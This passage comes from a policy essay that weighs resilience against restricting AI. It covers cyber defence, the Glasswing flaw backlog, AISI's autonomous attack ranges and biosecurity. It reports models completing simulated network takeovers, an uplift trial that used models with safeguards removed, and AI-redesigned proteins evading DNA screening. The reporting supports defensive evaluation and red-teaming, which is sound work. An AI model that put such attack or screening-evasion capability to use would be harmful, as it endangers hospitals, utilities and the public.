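| Patching a flaw that attackers already use | 43 days (median) | Shorter, but new flaws keep appearing |
| A vaccine against a new virus | About 11 months | Longer |
| Securing AI developers' hardware supply chains and buildings | Probably years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Much longer |
| A major AI law | About 3 years and 3 months | Much longer |

Patching seems to fit easily within the buffer, which measures only how long defenders have before attackers get a new tool. After that, defenders have much less time, because a published patch also reveals the flaw it fixes. Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser, according to its developer, Anthropic. By the end of October 2026, Epoch AI had shown that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could also turn Firefox patches into attacks,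 for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

A hospital that normally takes 43 days to patch a flaw therefore has to use the buffer to become much faster at patching, or to limit what an intruder can reach through an unpatched flaw. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, says that a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, can't change its tactics in a week.

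The vaccine figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because researchers could start work only once they had the virus. Society can't use a buffer to make a vaccine against a pathogen no one has seen, but it can use one to prepare things that shorten the later work or help against many diseases. Toner suggests broad-spectrum antivirals, factories that can quickly expand production, and stockpiles of protective equipment.

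Society is exposed for roughly the time a defence takes, minus the buffer and any head start. Suppose a defence takes 18 months and the buffer is six. If work begins when the capability first appears, society is exposed for a year. Restricting the capability so that it becomes widely available three months later would cut this to nine months, as would starting work three months earlier. Toner proposes two corresponding ways to lengthen a buffer, which are targeted efforts to slow the spread of a capability and better forecasts of which capabilities are coming. For example, AI companies now run trials to see how much their models help people make biological weapons.

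Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's programme needs no such forecast, but it only helps if the work has actually begun.

### Is anyone using the time?

So far, society has only partly used the time it has to prepare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested". Some measures, such as plans for responding to cyberattacks, are fairly mature, while others, such as software that detects AI-generated content, are at an early stage. There is little concrete evidence about how well most of them work against AI risks, and the report's examples come from earlier dangers that did not involve AI.

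Uneven progress matters because one weak part can hold back the rest. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed delayed because airline staff could not get to work by road or rail. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still found gaps in putting incident response into practice. It described handling cyber threats after Mythos as crucial preparation for the models that would follow in the coming months and years.

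The largest sum in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a $25 billion pledge by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. It covers several causes, including technical solutions for AI resilience, so the share for resilience is unclear. The other new commitments are much smaller. OpenAI promised $50 million for work such as AI literacy and community projects, and Anthropic promised $10 million for research on AI's economic effects. Microsoft and OpenAI have a joint $2 million fund, and AISI offered up to £4 million in grants. These four commitments total about $67 million, or 0.2% of what private investors put into generative AI in 2024.

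That comparison leaves out ordinary spending on cybersecurity and public health, which also makes society more resilient to AI. It leaves out some relevant research too, such as a US defence project to translate old software into a programming language that prevents a common class of security flaws. Even so, the report describes known investment in resilience as limited compared with the possible scale of the risks.

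The United States has also been losing people who do this work. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) leads the defence of the country's civilian networks and keeps the public list of flaws that attackers are using. MeriTalk reports that CISA's staff fell from about 3,300 in January 2025 to 2,389 that December, and that its acting director spoke of further losses in 2026. The president's budget proposal for the following year would cut up to 766 more full-time employees and as much as $707 million, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).

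There are signs of a change of course. CISA's acting director plans to hire 300 people, according to The Record's *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA cuts*. But adding all of them to the December 2025 workforce would still leave the agency with about 600 fewer people than it had in January 2025. In August 2026, members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, to examine whether CISA could still do its job (Office of Rep. Walkinshaw, 2026).

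Legal requirements can also disappear. Toner gives the rules on screening DNA orders in President Biden's executive order on AI as one example of a useful defence. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and in May he told officials to revise or replace the screening framework that had resulted from it. In Europe, AI developers including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed a code of practice that commits them to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These reports could show governments which defences to strengthen, but when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared, it was too early to tell whether they would.

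### Why governments invest so little

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor blame weak investment mainly on decades of added procedures and opportunities to block decisions, which have left the American state less able to act. They point out that Congress and federal agencies have taken no concrete action even on measures both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers. They add that restrictions are morally satisfying because they put the burden on the companies that create the risk.

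This explains a lot, but not the cuts at CISA, where the administration acted quickly in the wrong direction. That looks more like a choice of priorities than an inability to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives another reason that would apply even to an efficient government. The benefits of resilience are spread across society, so each company or agency has too little incentive to pay for it, and AI developers bear only part of the losses if their products cause harm. Governments can change these incentives with tax credits, purchasing rules or liability.

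Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if restrictions can gain only a few months, the urgent priority is to invest in resilience. That follows only if governments use those months. Where a government has not started preparing, a short delay achieves little, and a resilience-first policy leaves people just as exposed. Narayanan and Kapoor also conclude that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking, which would help with every later technology too. They are probably right, but such reform is likely to take much longer than a few months.

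### Measuring readiness

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to assess how prepared a country is before an attack happens, based on methods from disaster planning. Its indicators fall into three categories. Vulnerability covers background conditions, such as how much a country relies on digital services. Coping capacity covers what the country could use straight after a shock, such as emergency services and medical stockpiles. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training more security specialists or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

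Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks. They identified several things to improve, including medical stockpiles, screening of purchases, and the government's own cybersecurity. But they did not give Australia a score, because they had no agreed standard of adequate resilience to compare it with and often no recent data. For biology, they relied on a health security index published in 2021. For cybersecurity, they found no index with usable detail. Their suggested stand-ins for the number of security professionals in a country include the number of people there who use GitHub, a website for sharing code.

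A government can therefore use the framework to see where to look, but not yet to tell whether it is ready. An index four years out of date is of limited use when attackers' tools improve every few months. Patching times would be a better indicator, because they measure what organisations actually do. Gandhi and colleagues also considered adding loss of control, but decided the definitions were not yet good enough to measure a society's readiness for it.

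### If progress is too fast

Toner does not claim that her strategy will definitely work. She does not "particularly like our chances" if AI advances so quickly that society faces several new kinds of misuse within a few years, along with economic disruption and geopolitical turmoil. Even a single threat could cause huge damage if the buffer were very short, or if changing how power companies and hospitals protect their systems proved extremely difficult. She still thinks making the most of each buffer is a better use of effort than restricting access.

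The cyber data suggest that buffers already overlap. According to a study reported by The Decoder, the length of the hacking tasks that leading models can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert, has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The study's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind is also 5.7 months. So by the time one capability becomes widely available, the leading models can handle tasks twice as long, and the buffer for those tasks has already begun. A defence that takes two years to build has to hold against capabilities about four doublings ahead of those that prompted it.

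Toner also worries that someone will discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Letting a model use more tokens, the small units of text it processes, can have a similar effect. When researchers raised the closed model GPT-5.3 Codex's limit from two million tokens to ten million, the tasks it could complete went from about 3 hours of expert work to 10.5. If open-weight models respond in the same way, a criminal could gain a new capability from a model downloaded months earlier, and defenders would get no warning from a new release.

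## Can resilience absorb AI-scaled cyberattacks and other misuse?

Resilience is more likely to work against cyberattacks than against any other misuse of AI, because societies have already absorbed several waves of them. Worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, caused billions of dollars in damage. In response, software companies paid people who reported flaws, built safer browsers and operating systems, automated their testing and got better at distributing patches. These measures helped against any worm, whoever had written it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that restricting access to computers played no part in the defence.

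Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about fuzzers, freely available programs for finding software flaws that became standard defensive tools. They think defenders gained more from fuzzers than attackers did, partly because the cybersecurity industry paid for most of them and partly because a company can examine its own systems far more closely than an outsider can. Language models build on the same tools, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask why these models should call for extraordinary measures if society coped with fuzzers.

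The argument depends on some features of software that help defenders. A company can scan a product for flaws before release, when attackers don't yet have a copy. After repairing a flaw, it can send the same patch to every customer at almost no cost. Most losses are also recoverable, since a company can restore files from a backup and a bank can refund a customer, although no one can make stolen medical records private again. In a two-week trial of early scanning, AISI staff used several frontier models to search a test version of their own research platform for faulty settings, and they found and fixed several real problems.

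### Harm that grows with the number of attempts

Resilience is well suited to phishing and fraud because the defences that already work against human fraudsters don't depend on knowing whether a person or a model wrote the message. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor list these defences: email filters, browser warnings about malicious websites, operating systems that block unauthorised access, and staff training.

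Suppose criminals send a million phishing emails. Filters stop 99%, so 10,000 arrive. One recipient in twenty gives away a password, and a second login check, such as a code on the user's phone, stops nine in ten of the resulting break-ins. The criminals get into 50 accounts. If AI lets them send ten million emails of the same quality, they get into 500. Improving the filter from 99% to 99.9% brings the number back to 50. If AI also makes the emails twice as persuasive, the number rises to 100, and defenders have to improve one of the other layers.

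Defenders can let some scam messages through, as long as banks and customers can bear the losses. High volume helps defenders a little, because a large email provider sees millions of attempts and can update its filter for all its users.

Criminals are getting better too. One criminal marketplace sells stolen personal data with AI-written profiles of the owners, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), a summary of Verizon's annual report on data breaches, says that phishing now succeeds more often. But AI also helps catch fraud. Anthropic says its Claude Mythos Preview model helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

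Defences good enough to make fraud bearable could still leave a power grid badly exposed, because the average result over many attempts matters most for fraud, while one successful attack on a grid may be a disaster. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, 100 attempts a year give about a 1% chance of at least one success, and 10,000 attempts give about 63%.

### AISI's simulated networks

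How many serious attacks AI makes possible depends on how much of the work it can do without a skilled person. AISI measures this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", involves a 32-step attack on a company network. The model starts by exploring the network and has to take complete control of it, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI later used the same range to test open-weight models.

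AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish this range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. It could not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on computers that run industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office systems in that range, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

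According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between the two models on The Last Ones could easily be chance. The change from no completions to several within a few months is much more important.

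Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company's network. They have no active defenders and lack common security tools, and a model is not penalised for setting off alarms. The model also starts with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it has access to them. AISI is building harder ranges with active defences.

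That cautious conclusion may still apply to many real organisations. Unlike a bank, a small water company may have no staff watching for intruders, so a range without defenders could be a fairly realistic test for it.

### Project Glasswing and the repair backlog

Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected defenders first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the programme on 7 April with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

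In June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including many in power, water, healthcare and communications (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that a major attack on any one of most of these partners could affect over 100 million people. This resilience measure depends on a temporary restriction, since defenders had a head start only because Anthropic withheld the model.

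By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version. These results are good evidence that defenders can use AI to search for flaws before attackers do.

Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many products use to handle video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. This finding fits less well with the comparison to fuzzers. Attackers with a similar model could find flaws that years of fuzzing had missed.

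Repairs have been much slower, especially in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find there. These were the figures on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Possible flaws that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Flaws that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
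| Reports that Anthropic or the firms sent to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws in these reports. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, so some may be false alarms. Even a finished patch protects only the people who install it.

The programme's most persistent critic is Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 202 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger when its dashboard showed 421. He also found that Claude overstated the danger, rating 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. By November the ledger listed 217 fixes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing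 Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Between Garrity's September audit and 2 November, the dashboard gained 11,813 possible flaws and 208 patches.

Some of the backlog is therefore harmless. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones, but someone still had to read them. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes bug bounty programmes, including curl's, that closed because they received more reports than they could handle. Bug bounties were one of the defences that got the internet through its earlier troubles, and many poor AI-written reports now make them harder to run.

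Companies that own their code are coping better. Anthropic's count excludes flaws the Glasswing partners fixed in their own products. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. Business customers of Anthropic's own scanning tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic thinks this was largely because they were repairing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers.

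The backlog is more dangerous because others can probably find the same flaws without Anthropic's models. The developers of OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote login, have seen a number of cases in which AI tools found a flaw and a different researcher later found it independently. Attackers can presumably rediscover these flaws too.

### Have attacks become worse?

Attackers are using AI, but the figures for 2025 and 2026 do not establish that AI has increased the total harm from cyberattacks.

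The most striking change predates Mythos Preview. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), software flaws overtook stolen passwords as the most common way into a network for the first time in the report's 19-year history. The report covers incidents between November 2024 and October 2025, and its researchers blame slow patching more than AI. The security company Rapid7 (2026) found that the number of serious new flaws with confirmed attacks rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. That increase is worrying, but the count alone can't establish that AI caused it.

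VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 495 security flaws for which evidence of real attacks first appeared in the first half of 2026. At that pace, the year's total would be about 12% higher than the 884 counted in 2025. The number of newly published flaws grew even faster, so newly attacked flaws fell from 1.9% to 1.4% of the number published. Attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws that AI tools had discovered.

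The trend in how much time defenders have is less clear. Attackers had already used 24% of these flaws by the day of publication in 2024, 29% in 2025 and 23% in the first half of 2026. In VulnCheck's breakdown by age, attackers had used 38% of the flaws by one month after publication in 2025 and 39% in early 2026. However, the median time between a flaw's publication and its addition to VulnCheck's list of attacked flaws fell. Attackers may be moving faster, but there is no sudden jump in these numbers.

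Counts of flaws are also a poor measure of damage, because one flaw can expose thousands of organisations and another only a handful. Financial losses would be a better measure, but the totals are rough. Anthropic suggests that cybercrime may cost the world around $500 billion a year, but admits that this is hard to estimate. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024, a third more than in 2023. Losses were therefore growing quickly before the latest models existed, so a further rise would not by itself be evidence that AI was responsible.

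In November 2026, Google's threat researchers reported that some attackers had let AI agents carry out whole stages of live intrusions, according to Help Net Security. In at least one operation, AI could turn a newly released patch into a working attack without human help.

The lack of a clear surge in attacks is mildly reassuring, but it isn't a clean test of resilience, because Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview during much of this period, which may have kept attacks down. The withholding can be only part of the explanation, because OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics consider GPT-5.5 equal to Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests.

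### Where absorption weakens

Fraud does well on the five tests. An attack on a hospital does worse, and an attack on several essential services at once might fail most of them.

| Test | Phishing and fraud | Attack on one hospital | Attack on power, water and communications together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society survives the first instance | Yes | Yes, though patients may die | Very probably, if services return within days |
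| People notice in time | Usually | Often only when systems stop | Often only when systems stop |
| A defence outruns the harm | Often, through central filters | Often not, because patching takes weeks | Only if operators have prepared backups |
| Defences fail separately | Mostly | Depends on shared networks and suppliers | Often not |
| Responders keep their ability to respond | Yes | Mostly, since other hospitals can help | Doubtful |

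Narayanan and Kapoor accept that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended and will be "at real risk". Many of these organisations can't simply install security updates faster. A hospital may need a manufacturer's approval before it changes a scanner, and a water company can't switch off its pumps whenever an update arrives. Some connected devices stay in use for 20 years. In November 2026, the security company SonicWall told customers with an older generation of network firewalls to replace them immediately, which a school with no money for new equipment can't do.

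Even fast patching can't protect systems before a patch exists. A group with suspected links to China exploited a flaw in VMware software for more than two months before the maker released a fix. Organisations with weak defences therefore need ways to limit the damage after a break-in, such as separating medical equipment from office email and keeping paper procedures ready. When attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours by operating switches manually. That could be harder on a fully automated grid with fewer engineers.

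Shared software creates a different problem, because an organisation can secure its own computers and still expose its customers. Optimizely sells a tool that companies load into their web pages to compare different versions. Hackaday reported that on 16 November 2026, a researcher found malicious code in files that Optimizely was serving for 178 organisations, including the BBC, CNN and HSBC. The code stole payment card numbers, among other things. The 178 organisations could not have prevented this by patching their own computers, but Optimizely could repair the flaw for all of them in one place.

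Other shared components are harder to repair. In the same week, researchers disclosed a flaw in Java, a system that runs software on servers around the world. The maker published a fix that afternoon, but each organisation has to replace every affected copy, including copies inside other software, which tools that check for outdated components may miss.

Central repair also carries a risk. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. It was an accident, but it spread through the rapid, automatic updates that cyber defence depends on. Pressure from AI makes it harder to balance releasing patches quickly against checking them first. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets some customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished reviewing them.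 Sending an update to a few machines first would catch many mistakes, but would leave the other machines exposed for longer.

Failures in power, water and communications can also spread from one to another. Water pumps need electricity, mobile phone masts have batteries that last only hours, and engineers restarting a grid need to talk to each other. On 28 April 2025, a technical failure cut power across mainland Spain and Portugal. Trains stopped, and phone networks failed as their batteries ran down. Operators restored nearly all of the supply by the next morning, with help from power lines to France and Morocco. Both countries absorbed this severe correlated failure, but nobody was attacking the repair work and the neighbouring grids were still running.

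### When an attack becomes unrecoverable

A society cannot recover from an attack when repairs take longer than people can manage without the service and nobody outside can help. A day without power costs billions and can kill people who depend on medical equipment. After several months, water, food and medicine would run short, including for the repair crews.

Physical damage could make an outage last that long. Utilities may wait more than a year for a large transformer, and a country that lost many at once could not restore them from a backup. Losing backups would also slow recovery. In 2017, the NotPetya attack destroyed all but one copy of a directory that the shipping company Maersk needed to run its network. The remaining copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected the office there. Maersk rebuilt its network in about ten days, which it might not have managed without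 that copy.

An unrecoverable attack seems unlikely for several reasons. No cyberattack has come close to being one. Criminals usually want payment, so they have little interest in destroying the economy they profit from, and governments have to fear retaliation. Operators also use different equipment and layouts, so an attack that works on one grid may fail on the next.

AI could weaken that last protection more than the others. Until now, adapting an attack to each target has taken scarce experts a long time. If a model could do that work, a small group could prepare attacks on many different utilities and launch them together. The Cooling Tower result makes this more plausible, although it came from a simulation without defenders. Keeping dozens of real systems out of action for months would also be much harder than attacking one simulated system. An attacker who wanted destruction for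 its own sake would lack the usual motives for restraint.

Resilience can therefore absorb most cyber misuse, though organisations that patch slowly will probably suffer heavy losses. It is less clear that resilience could absorb a long, simultaneous failure of essential services. Narayanan and Kapoor's cybersecurity proposals focus on finding weaknesses before attackers do, which would not be enough on its own. Governments would also need to pay for spare transformers and offline copies of critical data, and require grid operators to practise restarting the grid without phones or outside power.

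## Can resilience absorb a single biological catastrophe?

As Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, an attacker who knows how to make a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain from laboratory work. Defenders can target these requirements even if AI makes the information easier to get.

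The case of Aum Shinrikyo gives this argument some support. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult had plenty of money, its own laboratories and members with scientific training. It tried several times to kill large numbers of people with biological weapons and failed, then turned to nerve gas.

Invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of finding reliable instructions, a 20% chance of getting the materials, a 10% chance of doing the laboratory work correctly and a 25% chance of completing the remaining steps. The overall chance is 0.1%. An AI model that supplies perfect instructions raises it to 0.5%. If suppliers then check their customers better and cut the chance of getting the materials to 2%, the overall chance falls to 0.05%, which is lower than before AI. The argument is weaker if AI helps with several steps. If the model also coached the attacker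 through the laboratory work, raising the chance of success at that step from 10% to 40%, the overall chance would rise back to 0.2%.

Checks on materials would also stop someone who had learned from a textbook or a former colleague, so they are useful even if AI turns out to add little. They still limit access, but to materials instead of models. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the world could restrict nuclear weapons to some extent because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck, and that AI has no equivalent. Biology may have one, because a virus sample is a physical object that can't be downloaded.

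It is harder to say how much AI adds to the danger. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research on chatbots and specialised biological design tools, and judged much of it speculative or limited in its methods. Better evidence has appeared since.

### Why one success matters so much

Stopping 999 of every 1,000 phishing attempts prevents roughly 99.9% of the losses. But if defences stop 999 of 1,000 attempts to release a disease that spreads from person to person, the one they miss could still cause a pandemic, because the damage from a release depends little on how much of the pathogen the attacker made. The World Health Organization estimates that COVID-19 led to about 14.9 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021.

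This applies only to contagious agents. A toxin can kill the people exposed to it, but they can't pass it on, so a toxin attack is closer to a bombing or a chemical attack, which countries have absorbed before.

Humanity would very probably survive an engineered pandemic, but governments might learn from it too late to help millions of people.

Defending people is also harder than defending computers. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask when publishing research with harmful uses will help defenders more than attackers. Attackers gain less if they would have found the knowledge anyway or can't apply it. Defenders gain more if an effective solution exists, enough people work on finding it, and it is easy to distribute.

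Publishing a software flaw can help defenders because a patch is often quick to write and cheap to distribute. But some viruses may have no good defence, and HIV still has no vaccine. Publishing how to make a new virus can help if researchers could develop a treatment in a reasonable time. Otherwise, it helps attackers and gives defenders little they can use.

Fuzzers are a weaker precedent for biology than for software. They helped software defenders because the defenders could fix the flaws that fuzzers found. A model equally good at finding weaknesses in the human immune system would not help defenders in the same way, because nobody can distribute a fix for those weaknesses overnight.

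Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a scientific publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. A chatbot can explain a difficult paper and answer questions about it, so it might bring less skilled people into that zone.

### What happened when novices used AI in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone in a Massachusetts laboratory on five tasks. Together the tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind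 and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates with and without AI is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues had assumed success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the 6.6% rate they observed without AI, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

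Other measures favoured the AI group slightly. Its members got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In growing human cells, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was wide, from 0.74 to 2.62, and they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded.

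Some of the results suggest that practical skill is a bottleneck. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells or careful handling look like. People who used AI more did not do better, and the AI group considered it less useful at the end than at the start. But more than half of the participants managed to grow cells with no mentor and no AI, which experts had expected to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor. So experts may overrate some of the barriers that defenders are counting on.

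The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, since the researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. But it may also understate what AI can do. Participants had only four hours of training in using the models, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

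In June 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The company nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

That is compatible with the trial, because it concerns a newer model and more capable users. But neither result reliably measures how much current models add to the danger. The trial didn't include skilled biologists, who may be better at noticing a model's mistakes and asking useful questions. Anthropic assessed its own product against a threshold it wrote itself, and knowing whether a model is above or below that threshold doesn't tell us how much more likely an attack has become. Repeating the trial with current models would help, as would a similar trial with trained biologists.

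### What forecasters expect

The danger has not been measured directly, so the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments to estimate it. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports their estimates of the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

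The median expert put it at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving problems with laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect that until after 2030, but the institute and the research group SecureBio found in tests in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that level.

The median expert estimated that the yearly risk of such an epidemic would rise to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. Two sets of measures together lowered the estimate to 0.4%. One would require AI companies to keep the weights of their leading models private and prevent users from getting around the safeguards. The other would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. If the yearly risk stayed the same for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about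 12% without the measures, 4% with them, and 3% at the original baseline.

Together, the measures remove almost 90% of the extra risk, but they include keeping model weights private, which Narayanan and Kapoor would class as nonproliferation rather than resilience. The published summary gives only the combined effect of the two sets of measures, so it can't show what screening would achieve if capable open-weight models were available.

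For another survey, the institute asked 30 of its top forecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the novice trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median respondent expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, about five times the real figure. The virologists were furthest off, with a median guess of 40%. After seeing the results, respondents lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. This estimate included laboratory accidents, and outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage with fewer deaths.

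By then AI had passed the virology test that the earlier panel had linked to a risk of 1.5%. The surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the lower estimate suggests that the first panel may have given too much weight to a written test. Despite the trial result, participants in the later survey were still concerned about future models, and put the risk at 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI.

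All these figures are personal judgements about something that has hardly ever happened. In the second survey, a quarter of respondents initially put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such estimates too weak to base policy on. The forecasts are more useful for comparing measures than for deciding exactly how worried to be. The experts expected screening to be part of an effective defence.

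### Screening orders for DNA

Many laboratories buy genes from companies that make DNA to order. Screening software compares each order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins, and staff review any match. The software is good at recognising known threats. When NIST, the US standards agency, gave the developers of several screening tools the same blind test, each tool caught more than 95% of the sequences of concern, according to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*.

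AI can also redesign a protein so that it looks unfamiliar. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) found that existing screening software could not reliably detect dangerous proteins that AI had altered this way. They worked with four DNA companies to develop updates to close the gap.

Khan and Thorat (2026), in *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*, give a detection rate of 97% after the update. eWeek's news report, *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, gives an average of 72%, with nearly all of the most hazardous designs caught. The rates probably differ because the 97% covers only the designs most likely to work like the original protein, while the 72% covers all of them. If so, 97% is the better guide to the danger, although it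 depends on a computer's prediction of which designs would work.

In follow-up research, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) conclude that updated screening software is effective against the design tools in wide use. They also cite laboratory tests with harmless proteins, which suggest that current design tools may not be good enough to make a protein that both works and evades screening. They expect this to change as the tools improve. Software that predicts what a sequence does, instead of checking what it resembles, would be a better defence, but none is ready for everyday use.

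Defenders in this part of biology can behave like software companies. Eric Horvitz, who started the research at Microsoft, imagined screening tools updating regularly in the background, as Windows does, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. The researchers found the flaw before any known attacker used it and shared the details only with people they trusted. Their work is a good example of what Narayanan and Kapoor want, because it improved safety and left the AI tools available.

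But better software only helps if suppliers use it, and screening is mostly voluntary. Some suppliers do not screen at all. Khan and Thorat describe a test in which American researchers, with the FBI's knowledge, placed disguised orders for hazardous DNA. Most of the suppliers filled the orders, including members of the industry's own screening group. The group replied that the system had worked as intended. That may be fair if the companies knew they were selling to legitimate scientists, but it is not very reassuring if an attacker could pass as one.

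The threat is also changing quickly. In April 2025 the US National Academies said that AI tools could not design a self-replicating organism such as a virus from scratch. That judgement needed revising by September, when, according to *ADAPT*, researchers published the first working genomes generated entirely by AI. The genomes were for viruses that infect bacteria, and existing software can still recognise them.

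### Finding an outbreak

If prevention fails, someone has to notice the disease. Doctors are most likely to notice it when several patients arrive with the same strange symptoms. A disease that spreads before people feel ill could therefore infect many people before anyone detects it. HIV had been spreading for decades when American doctors first described AIDS in 1981.

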